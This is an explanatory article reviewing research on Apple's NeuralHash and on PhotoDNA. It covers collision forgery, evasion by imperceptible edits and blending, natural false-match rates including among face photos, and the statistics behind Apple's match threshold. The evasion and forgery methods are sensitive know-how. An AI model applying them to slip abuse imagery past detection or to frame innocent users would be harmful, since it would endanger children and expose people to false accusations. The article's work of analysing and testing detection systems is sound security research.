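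Athalye's program uses a different procedure. It first looks for a collision without regard to appearance, then alternates between shrinking the alteration and keeping the hash on target. It measures the alteration by its overall size and by how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. An optional setting blurs the alteration at every step, which can make the result look less like "glitch art" but can also slow the search or stop it from succeeding. Athalye described the code as a demonstration and thought adjusting it might give much better results.

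A forger who doesn't need to start from a particular photo could also use an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The software feeds the generator's output into NeuralHash, follows the gradient back through both networks, and adjusts the list of numbers rather than the pixels directly. In principle the result should look more natural, because the generator tends not to produce speckles or odd patches of colour. But the list is usually only a few hundred numbers long, so the search has far fewer values to adjust to satisfy all 96 conditions.

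### How often it worked

Athalye's examples proved that the attack was possible, but a few successes give little evidence of how often it fails. Struppek and colleagues ran it on 10,000 photos from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. The same team reported the results in a shorter paper, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash*.

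The researchers used the hashes of 20,580 dog photos in place of Apple's list. For each ImageNet photo, the program picked the hash on this list closest in Hamming distance to the photo's own, then altered the photo to try to give it that hash. The program stopped when the two hashes were identical or after 10,000 steps.

The attack succeeded for 90.81% of the photos. The altered versions had an average SSIM of 0.965 with their originals, and the search took 1,190 steps on average. The standard deviation was 1,435 steps, larger than the average, so most photos probably needed fewer than 1,190 steps while a few needed several thousand. About 920 photos still did not match when the search ended, though some of them might have matched with more steps or different settings.

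Some of the forgeries were more visibly altered than the average SSIM suggests. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that most contained patches of colour, which were often hardly noticeable but sometimes conspicuous. Their pixel measurements fit this description. The typical alteration, if spread evenly over the picture, amounts to at most about 3% of the full brightness range, but the most heavily altered value in a picture changed by up to about 31% of the range on average. A few small patches can stand out to a viewer but barely lower the SSIM, because it is averaged over the whole picture.

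### One target or thousands

Choosing the nearest hash made the task easier. If each bit behaves like an independent coin toss, the nearest of 20,580 hashes is typically about 29 bits away, compared with 48 for a hash picked at random, leaving about 19 fewer bits to correct. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that the bits behave almost this way for photos without people, but not for faces. Some of the photos probably started even closer, because the dog photos come from ImageNet, where 120 of the 1,000 categories are dogs. Giving one dog photo the hash of another is also a weak example of matching unrelated images.

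The team illustrated the attack with a photo of a protest march, altered so that its hash matched that of a different picture. The original hash was a064edd4efdcebe990d2e6a6 and the target was ba61ebe4ff9c49f990f0a6a7. This was an unusually easy case because the two hashes differ in only 19 bits.

The researchers made the task easier by targeting the listed hash nearest to the picture's own. That is the right test for an attacker who holds thousands of listed hashes and wants to trigger any match, but an attacker who knows only one listed hash has to reach it however far it is from the picture's original hash.

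The examples in Athalye's documentation show that this is possible too. One alters Lena, a standard test photo, to match the hash of another called Barbara. Their hashes originally differed in 52 of the 96 bits, slightly more than the average for unrelated hashes. The Picard picture started 49 bits from its target. These are selected successes and don't give a success rate, so it remains unclear how much lower than 90.81% the rate would be for a single fixed target, or how much worse the pictures would look.

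### The same attack in 2020

Earlier work on other hashes suggests that matching a chosen hash is not very hard. In November 2020, nine months before Apple's announcement, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer of Facebook forged exact collisions on nine different 256-bit hashes (*Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*). Guessing would have taken about 2<sup>256</sup> tries.

Six of the hashes used neural networks. The other three were hand-designed and had no learned parts:

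- **aHash** shrinks the picture to a small grid and compares each cell with the average brightness, much like the four-square toy hash in the first section.
- **dHash** compares each cell with its neighbour.
- **pHash** breaks the picture down into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and uses only the coarse ones.

For each hash, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer took 1,000 random pairs of photos from different ImageNet categories and 1,000 pairs from the same category. They altered one photo in each pair to match the other's hash. The success rate was between 94.1% and 100% for the hashes that used neural networks, 100% for aHash, 97.0% for dHash and 97.3% for pHash. Pairs from the same category were slightly easier to match.

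Educated Guesswork doubted that every perceptual hash must allow a picture to share a hash with something that looks nothing like it. Its example was a hash that is just an eight-by-eight copy of the picture, since two pictures with the same tiny copy would have to look roughly alike. aHash differs from this example because it keeps only one bit per cell, recording whether the cell is lighter or darker than average, and that difference can be too small to see. The forger can therefore leave the picture's main features alone in many places and adjust only the cells on the wrong side of the average.

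The 2020 forgeries were rougher than the later ones against NeuralHash. Their average SSIM was between 0.61 and 0.76 for the hashes with a reported score, compared with 0.965 for the NeuralHash forgeries. The fixed targets may be part of the reason, but Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer also gave appearance very little weight to get as many exact collisions as possible. The pictures and hashes differed too, so comparing the scores doesn't show how much a fixed target reduces image quality.

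They also tried making two pictures match at an earlier stage of the calculation. If the outputs match at any stage, they match at every later stage. In NeuralHash, two pictures with the same 128 features would have the same hash whatever matrix came next, so Apple could not have stopped this kind of forgery by changing the matrix's random numbers. Matching at a very early stage tended to turn the altered picture into the target itself, which defeats the purpose. Matching at the later layers of the network preserved the original picture much better.

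Forgeries rarely worked against a hash built on an unrelated design. This supports the view that retraining NeuralHash would have made existing forgeries useless. Apple's plan went against Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's conclusion that a company must keep its algorithm unpublished to guarantee the system's security.

### What a forger would still have needed

Apple's system needed an exact match, so a nearly matching hash was useless to a forger. A commenter in Cornelius's thread, quoted by Lightrun, announced "another working collision", but the two hashes, 32da5083d4f9db9d45b4c397 and 32da5083c4f9db9d45b4c397, differ in one bit.

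A forged picture would also have had to match on the victim's phone, where the hash can differ by several bits from the one the forger calculated. The match is more likely to fail if the forger's search stops as soon as all 96 numbers have the right sign, because some of them may be barely past zero. A small rounding difference could then change a sign, as could the compression that many messaging apps apply to photos.

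A larger margin in the loss makes the match more robust. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer used a smooth step that turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. For a target bit of 1, they required a value of at least 0.55, slightly above the 0.5 boundary. They noted that a stricter requirement might help a forgery work on other systems, but would change the picture more. Athalye confirmed the published collisions by hashing the saved files with Ygvar's script, which shows that they survived being saved, but not that an iPhone would have computed the same hashes.

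The forger would also have needed a hash that was on Apple's list. Cornelius and Athalye could pick any target, but a match with a beagle's hash would not have counted toward Apple's threshold. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that hashing a collection of abuse images would probably have produced some of the listed hashes. The forger couldn't have told which ones, though, because Apple hid both the list and the result of each comparison. The forger would therefore have had to send more pictures than the threshold required, without knowing how many matched.

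A government with access to the list, or the power to add to it, would not have had this problem. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe how such an attacker could alter photos that circulate among its critics, such as pictures of a protest, to match listed hashes and spread them on social media. The matches would point to the people who had saved the photos. This would work only if the attacker could also see the matches. In Apple's design, that depended on the match threshold, the second hash and the human reviewers.

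## How much must a copy be changed before it no longer matches?

Under Apple's exact matching, a copy of a listed picture no longer matches once any one of the 96 bits in its NeuralHash changes. Forging a match means altering a different picture until all 96 bits equal the target's, and about 48 of them typically differ at the start.

Evasion is easier still because NeuralHash divides up its features with a separate boundary for each bit, and crossing any one of them changes the hash. If the 96 boundaries point in random directions, a picture is typically three or four degrees from any given boundary but on average only about 0.07 degrees from the nearest one. A random shift of 0.07 degrees would change the hash less than 4% of the time. An attacker who has the network can do much better because the gradient gives the direction of the nearest boundary.

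### Changes too small to see

Struppek and colleagues tested white-box evasion on the same 10,000 ImageNet photos they had used for their forgeries. This time, the gradient search moved each hash away from its original value and stopped at the first changed bit. One version of the attack could alter the whole picture, another could alter only the outlines of objects, and a third changed as few pixels as possible.

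| | Success rate | Average SSIM | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evasion, whole picture** | 100% | 0.9999 | 5 |
| **Evasion, outlines only** | 99.95% | 0.9996 | 150 |
| **Evasion, few pixels** | 98.21% | 0.9989 | 3,095 |
| **Forgery** | 90.81% | 0.965 | 1,190 |

When the search could alter any pixel, it changed the hash of every picture. The largest change to any value in a picture averaged only about one brightness level out of 255, which nobody would notice. A version of the search that altered only a few pixels changed an average of 21.5 out of 129,600, and for some photos a single pixel was enough.

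Accepting hashes that differ by a few bits would not stop this attack. Struppek and colleagues repeated the whole-picture attack, requiring larger and larger distances between the original and altered hashes, up to half of the bits. It worked on every photo at every distance. When more than half of the bits had changed, the average SSIM was still about 0.96, close to the figure for forgeries. Two unrelated photos also differ in about half of their bits, so a rule loose enough to catch these copies would also match unrelated photos.

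A looser rule would still have helped with accidental changes. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, let up to 20% of the bits differ, or 19 of NeuralHash's 96, and NeuralHash then matched all the copies they had mildly compressed, cropped, rotated or otherwise edited. White-box attacks nevertheless succeeded every time. That is unsurprising, because those attacks could alter the picture far more than the ones in the table, but the earlier results show that an attacker did not need to change it that much.

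### Ordinary edits

Hashes also change when people edit photos for ordinary reasons. Struppek and colleagues applied common edits, one kind at a time, to 1,281,167 ImageNet photos and counted the bits that changed. NeuralHash held up well against moderate compression, which changed about 2% of the bits on average. It did poorly with geometric edits such as shifting, rotating or mirroring a picture. Some of these changed more than a quarter of the bits, though a person would easily recognise the photo.

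A 2% change is about two bits per hash, and even one changed bit prevents an exact match. If every bit had an independent 2% chance of changing, only about 14% of the compressed copies would keep an identical hash. The real share was probably higher, because a few badly affected pictures can account for much of the average change.

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* said that a photo keeps the same hash when someone slightly crops it, resizes it or converts it to black and white. The test gives some support to the black-and-white claim, since changing colour strength altered only 1% to 2% of the bits. It isn't a fair check of the cropping and resizing claims, because the researchers kept every picture at its original dimensions and filled any empty area with black. A "downsized" photo was therefore a small picture inside a black frame. An ordinary smaller file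 has no frame, and NeuralHash scales every picture to 360 by 360 pixels anyway. Ygvar's first tests had supported Apple on resizing but not on cropping.

Struppek and colleagues think the network handles geometric changes poorly because Apple mainly trained it to ignore changes of colour. This is a guess, and it doesn't fully fit the results, since shifting the hue also changes colour but altered 10% to 15% of the bits. If it is right, Apple could have reduced the problem by training on more kinds of edit. Struppek and colleagues expected such training to force attackers to make larger changes, but not to stop them.

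### Blending two photos

Bhatia and Meng based their black-box attacks on the way a hash shifts when someone blends two photos. A blend of photos *x*₁ and *x*₂ is

*I* = α*x*₁ + (1 − α)*x*₂,

where α is the share of the first photo, from 0 to 1. Suppose the two photos' hashes differ in 48 bits. If the hash moved exactly in proportion to the blend, an equal mixture would differ from each photo's hash in 24 bits. A mixture with three quarters of the first photo would differ from the first photo's hash in 12 bits and from the second's in 36. NeuralHash came close to this pattern on average over many pairs of photos, and Bhatia and Meng call the property approximate linearity.

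They compared it with an ideal perceptual hash, adapted from cryptographers' model of a perfect hash function. The ideal hash assigns a random code to each new picture, unless the picture looks the same as an earlier one, in which case it reuses that picture's code. An equal mixture of two photos looks like neither, so its code should differ from each photo's in about 48 bits. As α rises, the code should stay unrelated to the first photo's until the mixture looks just like that photo, and then become identical in one jump. Someone making small changes to a picture would get no hint of which changes were bringing its code closer to a target. With NeuralHash, the number of matching bits gives that hint.

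As Hector Martin pointed out, no hash can always give look-alike images the same code, so no real hash can reach this ideal. A hash's code could still jump unpredictably whenever it changes, but NeuralHash's code mostly doesn't jump that way.

Approximate linearity made three things possible without the weights:

- **Evasion.** Mixing in a little of an unrelated photo changed the hash in all 10,000 pairs that Bhatia and Meng tried. The average SSIM was 0.981, so the changes were more visible than in the white-box attacks, and in a few cases the SSIM fell below 0.7.
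- **Near-collisions.** A program searched for mixtures of 250 photos whose hashes were close to a chosen one. Over 150 target hashes, the results averaged about six standard deviations above the 50% agreement expected by chance. One standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, so roughly 80% of the bits were right and 19 were wrong.
- **Information leakage.** They could guess which of ten categories a photo belonged to from its hash more often than chance would allow, especially for photos with a clear subject and little clutter.

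The six standard deviations partly reflect selection. The program generated about 1,000 mixtures for each target and favoured the closest, and the best of 1,000 random hashes would already be about three standard deviations above chance. The mixtures also often shared colours and shapes with the target photo, so they are weaker examples of unrelated pictures with similar hashes. None matched exactly, but a system that allowed 20% of the bits to differ would have accepted some.

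Bhatia and Meng proposed passing NeuralHash's output through a cryptographic hash, which hides how close two outputs are. They acknowledged that this does nothing against evasion, because two outputs that differ by one bit before the extra step still differ after it.

### A more favourable result

*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) argued that earlier studies had judged perceptual hashes unfairly because they set no realistic limits on the attacker. The paper tested six black-box attacks on 100 ImageNet photos, capping both the visible change and the number of hashes an attacker could request. The best attack on NeuralHash succeeded on 28% of the photos, and the other five succeeded on between 0% and 14%. None of the six brought a NeuralHash within 10% of a chosen target.

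This study counted an attack as evasion only if it changed more than 30% of the bits. That threshold makes sense for a system that tolerates small differences, but Apple required an exact match, so changing one bit was enough. The study's cap on requests also suits a hash that runs on a company's server better than one that runs on the attacker's own phone. The study is therefore better evidence about tolerant systems than about Apple's. Its results for tolerant systems roughly agree with those of Sun and colleagues, whose black-box attacks succeeded 35.2% of the time when hashes could differ in up to 20% of their bits and still match.

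Madden and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to randomness, because a slight change to a picture flips bits unpredictably and misleads an attacker estimating the gradient from hashes alone. This is compatible with approximate linearity, since the hash can shift steadily over a large change, such as a blend of two photos, while individual bits behave erratically over a small one.

### Copies that did not match

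Most of these studies altered pictures and then looked at the hashes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel instead looked for copies that were already present in CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces. They identified at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates that they thought should share a hash with another photo, and counted how many did. They put the false-negative rate, the share of such copies that NeuralHash missed, at 64.7%. (The 1,559 matches they list would make it 66.3% by their own formula, a difference too small to matter here.)

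They then blurred the whole collection in several ways and repeated the count. The rate ranged from 47.3% for heavily blurred photos to 77.3% for photos with only the faces blurred. These figures compare blurred photos with other blurred photos, so they don't measure how often a blurred copy would match a sharp original. Heavy blurring probably lowered the rate because it removed the small details that distinguish near-duplicates.

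Some of the misses shouldn't count as failures. The near-duplicates include the same photo with a different colour filter, which NeuralHash ought to match, but also separate photos of one person in almost the same pose, which aren't the copies of known images Apple was looking for. Celebrity portraits are also a narrow test, and the researchers had no CSAM to check their results against. However, they counted only identical hashes, which is the right test for Apple's protocol, and Apple told them it had reproduced all of their results.

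If close to 65% of real copies had failed to match, the system would have missed quite large collections. An account would have needed about 85 listed photos, on average, to reach the initial threshold of 30 matches. Forsyth, who had seen Apple's own tests, gave no figure for comparison.

### Was Apple trying to stop evaders?

Eric Rescorla, who writes Educated Guesswork, didn't think the extraction of NeuralHash had changed much, noting that a determined evader could already turn off iCloud Photos. On this view, the system was meant to find people who kept collections in iCloud and took no precautions, so how often it matches unaltered and casually edited copies matters more than how well gradient attacks work.

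Forsyth also thought that evaders would get no feedback from the matching system, so they couldn't find out which images were safe to upload. The extraction of NeuralHash removed much of this protection, because anyone could now compare a picture's hash before and after a change. They still couldn't read the list, which might contain several versions of the same picture, so a changed hash made a match unlikely but didn't rule it out.

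Rescorla's reply works best for someone hiding their own collection. His definition of evasion also includes distributing an altered image undetected, and there the reply is weaker, because the recipients need no technical skill and may well leave iCloud Photos on. Their copies would go unmatched until a child-safety organisation found the altered version and added its hash to the list. The reply would also fail for any scanner that users could not turn off.

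## How often do unrelated photographs match when nobody has tampered with them?

For most iCloud customers, who would never have been a forger's target, the risk of a false match came from natural collisions. In its August 2021 threat review, Apple reported that it had compared 100 million photos that were not CSAM with hashes made from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches, which staff confirmed by looking at the pictures. A separate test on about 500,000 adult pornographic images produced none.

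Apple set the match threshold by assuming a worst case of one false match per million photos, higher than the measured rate of 3 in 100 million. It also assumed a photo library larger than any customer's. Under those assumptions, a threshold of 30 matches kept the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. Apple described the safety margin as two orders of magnitude, although one in a million is only about 33 times the measured rate.

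Neither test measures the match rate precisely. Three matches in 100 million are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 to 9 in 100 million. The adult images are probably closer in subject to the pictures on the list, but half a million is a small sample. Even if the true rate for such images were six in a million, a test of that size would produce no matches about 5% of the time. The test therefore could not confirm that one in a million was a safe assumption for them.

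### The chance of thirty false matches

Suppose a library holds *N* photos, each with the same small chance *p* of a false match, and one false match makes another no more likely. The number of false matches then closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. The average number is λ = *Np*, and the chance of at least 30 is

P(30 or more) = Σ e<sup>−λ</sup> λ<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!,

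with the sum taken over every *k* from 30 upwards. For a million photos at one in a million each, λ is 1. The first term is e<sup>−1</sup>/30!, and 30! is about 2.65 × 10<sup>32</sup>, so the term is about 1.4 × 10<sup>−33</sup>. All the later terms together add only about 3% to it.

| Photos in the library | Average false matches | Chance of at least one | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
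| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 3 × 10<sup>−63</sup> |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1 × 10<sup>−33</sup> |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% | 4 × 10<sup>−20</sup> |
| 5 million | 5 | 99% | 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| 10 million | 10 | almost 100% | 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |

The chance reaches one in a trillion (10<sup>−12</sup>) at about 5.8 million photos. Educated Guesswork pointed out that the library size Apple assumed can be worked out from its figures, but did not calculate it. If Apple chose the smallest threshold that met its target, it assumed a library of between about 5.4 and 5.8 million photos.

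At the worst-case rate, most people with a million photos would have had at least one false match, but that alone would not have exposed any of their pictures.

Apple's cautious threshold would also have shielded people with small collections of CSAM from detection. If Apple had relied on the false-match rate it measured, a threshold of nine matches would have met the same target for the same library. Apple said it might change the threshold after more testing, but would always keep its one-in-a-trillion promise. The testing would have required test collections, because Apple could not identify matches in real accounts below the threshold.

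### When errors come in groups

The tiny numbers in the table depend on the errors being independent. Tsai quotes an objection from privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis about burst shots, which are photos a phone takes of one scene in rapid succession. Apple's system removed duplicate photos, but the frames of a burst are different photos of the same subject. If one happened to match a listed image, several others might too.

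In an extreme case, a library of a million photos consists entirely of ten-frame bursts, and the frames of each burst either all match or all fail to match. The average number of false matches is still one, but there are now only 100,000 independent chances, and three matching bursts are enough to produce 30 false matches. The probability of that is about one in 6,500, compared with 1 × 10<sup>−33</sup> in the table.

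At Apple's worst-case rate, a burst of 30 frames that all had the same hash would have a one-in-a-million chance of flagging its owner. If 100 million accounts each held one such burst, about 100 would pass the threshold at that rate, or about three at the measured rate.

Real bursts are less uniform than this. In an informal test, the blog post *Apple, CSAM Scanning, and You* hashed repeated shots of a games cabinet. Three photos taken with a flash had three different hashes, while two of three handheld shots with the exposure locked had the same hash. Six photos are weak evidence, but they are consistent with other evidence that NeuralHash often misses near-duplicates. Photos within many bursts would therefore have different hashes, so Apple's figure was probably too low for people who take a lot of bursts, but by much less than the extreme case suggests. Apple could have tested this by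 running whole photo libraries through the system and counting matches per library, but its threat review reports only totals for individual photos.

The calculation also assumes that every customer's photos have the same error rate. If one kind of picture collides ten times as often as in Apple's worst case, someone with a million such pictures has the odds shown in the table's last row.

### Lewis's estimates

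Lewis had tried to work out the error rate before Apple published it. *Obfuscated Apples*, a post of 10 August 2021, estimated it by working backwards from Apple's promise of one in a trillion. Lewis used a threshold of 10, from an example in Apple's technical summary, and assumed that an average customer adds three or four photos a day. On those guesses, Apple could keep its promise with a false-match rate of about 1 in 2,900 photos. At that rate, a new parent who took 50 photos a day would have a 6% chance of passing the threshold within a year.

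Three days later, Apple published figures that made this estimate obsolete. Its worst-case false-match rate was about 350 times lower than Lewis's, and its threshold was three times higher. At that rate, the parent's 18,250 photos a year would produce an average of 0.02 false matches. But Lewis was right that a threshold suited to the average customer could be too low for people who take many photos, and Apple addressed this by assuming an enormous library.

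Lewis, in *Revisiting First Impressions* (2021), accepted that the new document had overturned some of these assumptions but questioned the tests behind it, because about 100 million photos is a small sample compared with the number people upload. WhatsApp had reported 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017, and Lewis guessed that iCloud's total was of a similar order. At that volume, Apple's measured rate would give about 135 false matches a day and its worst-case rate about 4,500, spread across many accounts. Lewis added that the false-match rate depends on the size of the list, which Apple had not disclosed, and that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of photo alike.

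Forsyth called the false-positive rate low and the resulting rate of false alerts extremely low, but again gave no figures.

### Two pairs in ImageNet

Brad Dwyer, a co-founder of Roboflow, hashed 1,431,168 ImageNet pictures with the extracted NeuralHash and looked for any that shared a hash. Roboflow (2021) published the results on 19 August as *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions*.

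Dwyer found 8,272 bit-for-bit duplicates and 595 further matches. Most of the 595 were correct, such as copies at different resolutions, a copy with a different watermark, a stretched copy and one with an arrow drawn on it. Only two pairs showed different things. One was a nail and a ski, and the other was a hatchet and a nematode worm. All four appeared against plain backgrounds, which leaves little except a simple shape to tell the pictures apart.

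Dwyer squared the number of images to get an error rate of 2 in 2 trillion pairs. Squaring counts every pair twice and also pairs each image with itself. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct pairs among *n* images, or about 1.02 trillion here, so the rate is about 2 in a trillion pairs, double Dwyer's figure.

This is not the same kind of rate as Apple's 3 in 100 million. Apple counted photos, and compared each photo with every hash on the list. If each comparison has a small chance *q* of a false match and the list has *M* entries, then the chance for one photo is roughly

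*p* = *Mq*.

A longer list gives each photo more chances to match. At Dwyer's corrected rate, a list of about 15,000 images would produce Apple's figure of 3 false matches in 100 million photos. A list of a million images would produce about 200 in 100 million, twice Apple's worst-case rate.

Dwyer did not know the size of the list either, but thought the two results roughly agreed if it held fewer than a million images. That was generous for a list of nearly a million. But a rate based on two pairs is very uncertain, and the true rate could easily be three times higher or several times lower. The search is better evidence that natural collisions exist than of how common they are. Dwyer concluded that NeuralHash performed better than expected, and guessed that it would do even better on the images it was built to find.

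### The birthday bound

Even two collisions are far more than an ideal 96-bit hash would give. If every code were equally likely and each picture's code were independent of the others, any two pictures would match with probability 2<sup>−96</sup>. A trillion pairs would then produce about 10<sup>−17</sup> collisions on average.

The number of hashes needed to find a first collision follows from the same count of pairs. A group of 23 people has 253 pairs, which is enough to make a shared birthday slightly more likely than not, although each pair has only a 1 in 365 chance. For the same reason, *n* hashes give about *n*²/2 pairs, and the average number of collisions is

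*n*²/2 × 2<sup>−96</sup> = *n*²/2<sup>97</sup>.

If NeuralHash's 96-bit hashes were random, the expected number of matching pairs among *n* hashes would reach one half when *n* is 2<sup>48</sup>, or about 281 trillion. A first collision would typically appear around that point, which cryptographers call the birthday bound. Dwyer found a collision among at most 1.4 million hashes, a little over 2<sup>20</sup>.

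### Collisions among faces

Photos of faces collide even sooner. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024) posted a first version of their study in November 2024 and published the full version at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. There they describe it as the first demonstration of exact natural collisions in NeuralHash. This overlooks Dwyer's two pairs, though their study found many more.

The researchers hashed six sets of 202,599 photos each: one taken from PASS, a collection of pictures without people; CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits; and four blurred versions of CelebA. They then inspected the matches by eye and counted a match as correct when they could not decide whether the two photos looked alike.

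| Photos | False collisions | Photos involved | Hashes before the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No people** | 0 | 0 | none found |
| **Sharp faces** | 12 | 24 | about 70,000 (2<sup>16.1</sup>) |
| **Only the face blurred** | 6 | 12 | about 70,000 (2<sup>16.1</sup>) |
| **Light blur** | 12 | 25 | about 38,000 (2<sup>15.2</sup>) |
| **Medium blur** | 126 | 260 | about 6,200 (2<sup>12.6</sup>) |
| **Heavy blur** | 270 | 588 | about 3,100 (2<sup>11.6</sup>) |

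The twelve collisions among sharp faces amount to about one per 1.7 billion pairs, roughly 300 times Dwyer's rate. No pictures without people collided, but at Dwyer's rate a set of this size would contain only about 0.04 colliding pairs on average. The result therefore does not show that such pictures never collide.

The researchers included blur partly because people who make CSAM may hide faces in it. The set with only the faces blurred is closest to that case and had the fewest false collisions. Heavy blur over the whole picture removes most of what distinguishes one portrait from another, so the last two rows are less relevant to ordinary use.

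Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested the newer version of NeuralHash found on Macs. It again gave 12 false collisions for sharp photos of faces and none for pictures without people. Blurred photos gave 50 false collisions under light blur and more than 1,000 under heavy blur.

### Why faces collide

To find out why, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 30,000 photos of each type and counted how often each bit was 1. Ideally, a bit is 1 in half of the hashes. For pictures without people, each of the 96 bits was 1 in between 35% and 65% of the hashes. For sharp faces, 30 bits fell outside that range, and for heavily blurred faces, 61 did.

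Matches are more likely when bits are biased, meaning that they take one value more often than the other. If bit *i* is 1 with probability *pᵢ*, the hashes of two unrelated photos have the same value for it with probability *pᵢ*² + (1 − *pᵢ*)². That is 0.5 for an unbiased bit and 0.68 for a bit that equals 1 for 80% of photos. If the bits are independent, multiplying these probabilities for all 96 bits gives the chance that the two hashes are identical.

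For sharp faces, the measured biases put the first collision at about 2<sup>43.5</sup> hashes. That is fewer than 2<sup>48</sup>, but still about 170 million times as many as it took to reach the observed collision. Bias alone therefore explains very little of why the collision came so early, and the bits must depend on one another. When two portraits agree on some bits, they are more likely to agree on the rest.

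The researchers also measured dependence directly by counting how often each pair of bits had the same value. Independent, unbiased bits agree about half the time. For sharp faces, 14% of bit pairs agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% for pictures without people. This test is not conclusive, because two independent bits that are both usually 1 will also agree often. The gap between 2<sup>43.5</sup> and 2<sup>16.1</sup> is much stronger evidence.

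The geometry of the hash suggests that the collisions in CelebA come mostly from pictures with similar features. Two pictures whose feature vectors are at right angles have a 2<sup>−96</sup> chance of sharing a hash, but at 20 degrees the chance is about 1 in 80,000. CelebA consists mostly of frontal portraits with similar framing. If the network places even a small share of them within 20 degrees of each other, those pairs will produce nearly all of the collisions.

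### From one collection to a whole service

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel then estimated what would happen with more photos. They calculated the length of an ideal hash that would have collided as often as NeuralHash did, which came to 30.7 bits for sharp faces. For an ideal hash of *n*′ bits, the share of *N* photos that collide with at least one other photo in the set is

1 − (1 − 2<sup>−*n*′</sup>)<sup>*N*−1</sup>.

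This gives 0.06% of a million sharp faces, 0.55% of 10 million and 5.46% of 100 million. For 100 million heavily blurred faces, it gives 77.51%.

The percentages rise with the number of photos because every photo in the set can match every other. Apple's phones would have compared photos with a fixed list, not with other customers' photos, so the rate per photo would not have risen as more people joined. The useful result is the rate per pair, which can be converted with the formula *p* = *Mq* to a rate per photo for a list of any size.

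| Images on the list | False matches per 100 million photos, at Dwyer's ImageNet rate | The same, at the rate for sharp faces |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 3 | 860 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 5,700 |
| 1 million | 200 | 57,000 |

Apple measured 3 false matches per 100 million photographs and assumed 100. The last column applies only if the list and the customer's library both consist of portraits like those in CelebA, which no real list does. Even then, the threshold of 30 matches would protect most people. With 100,000 portraits on the list, a customer with 100,000 portraits would have an average of 5.7 false matches and a just under one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the threshold. That chance rises steeply with the size of the library, to about 0.3% for a customer with 300,000 portraits.

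The data therefore do not fully support the study's conclusion that large-scale use would probably flag a substantial number of innocent users. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that the threshold and later checks could greatly reduce the number of false reports. They also describe their work as a test of NeuralHash's claimed error rate of one in a trillion, but Apple made that claim about accounts, not single photos. Their results do undermine the idea that one error rate applies to every kind of picture.

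### A list that nobody outside can examine

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold CSAM to help them run tests on it, but had received no positive reply when they submitted the study. They caution that CelebA has little variety of setting, that more than 70% of its pictures show white people, and that error rates on real CSAM may be somewhat lower. Apple confirmed that it had reproduced their results, so the counts are not in doubt, but they come from celebrity portraits and do not give the rate against NCMEC's list. The researchers also found similar problems in PhotoDNA.

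Apple's own test used that list, so it is the most relevant measurement, though also the hardest to check. The result already reflects the list's size, so it can be used without knowing that size. Apple's two-government rule would probably have lowered the rate by making the list on customers' phones shorter than the one it tested. But Apple did not disclose what was in the 100 million photos. If few of them were close portraits, the rate for customers who mostly photograph people could be much higher than the average of 3 in 100 million.

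Outsiders can find kinds of photo that collide unusually often, but they cannot tell how many such pictures are on the list. The audit Apple offered would have checked which organisations' hashes went into the database, not how often innocent photos matched them. A better test could have kept the list secret. Researchers could have chosen a varied collection of photos, including bursts and family portraits, and had NCMEC report only the number of matches for each type. Lewis wrote that if Apple had verified its error rate in a way others could check, it would have answered many of the technical objections, though not the moral ones.

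## Are older hashes such as PhotoDNA harder to fool?

Apple never used NeuralHash to detect CSAM, but other companies have used PhotoDNA for that purpose since 2009. Microsoft and Hany Farid, then a professor at Dartmouth College, built PhotoDNA without machine learning, and Microsoft later gave the rights to NCMEC. In 2023 the European Commission said more than 150 organisations were using it.

PhotoDNA recognises everyday copies better than NeuralHash does, and researchers took longer to break it, but it does not withstand deliberate attack. In March 2026 three researchers reported forging PhotoDNA matches on a laptop in minutes.

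### How PhotoDNA works

Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's full algorithm, so descriptions of it rely on partial accounts by its makers and reconstructions by outsiders. According to *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024), the program turns a picture grey, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it adds up the rises and falls in brightness separately, both across and down, which gives four numbers from 0 to 255. The resulting 144 numbers take one byte each, so a PhotoDNA hash is 144 bytes, or 1,152 bits, long. That is twelve times the length of a NeuralHash.

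Suppose four pixels in a row have brightness values of 10, 30, 25 and 60. From left to right, the brightness rises by 20, falls by 5 and rises by 35, so a simplified version of the hash records a total rise of 55 and a total fall of 5. Brightening the whole row by 10 changes neither total, but brightening only the second pixel by 2 changes them to 57 and 7.

Two PhotoDNA hashes count as a match if the distance between them is below a threshold. The most common measure seems to be the Euclidean distance,

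d(x, y) = √( Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² ),

with the sum taken over all 144 numbers. If every number differed by 12, the distance would be 144. Microsoft has not disclosed its measure or its threshold. Steinebach suggests a threshold between 150 and 175, which lets each number be off by roughly 12 to 15 if the differences are even.

This makes PhotoDNA more tolerant of differences between images than Apple's exact matching. Steinebach tested it on 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses. At a threshold of 150, it recognised about 99% of compressed or resized copies, the usual changes when people share photos. It did much worse on cropped copies, despite its reputation for handling them. It also had no built-in way to handle mirrored or rotated pictures, although Microsoft said in June 2023 that an update would cover both.

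### Twelve years of secrecy

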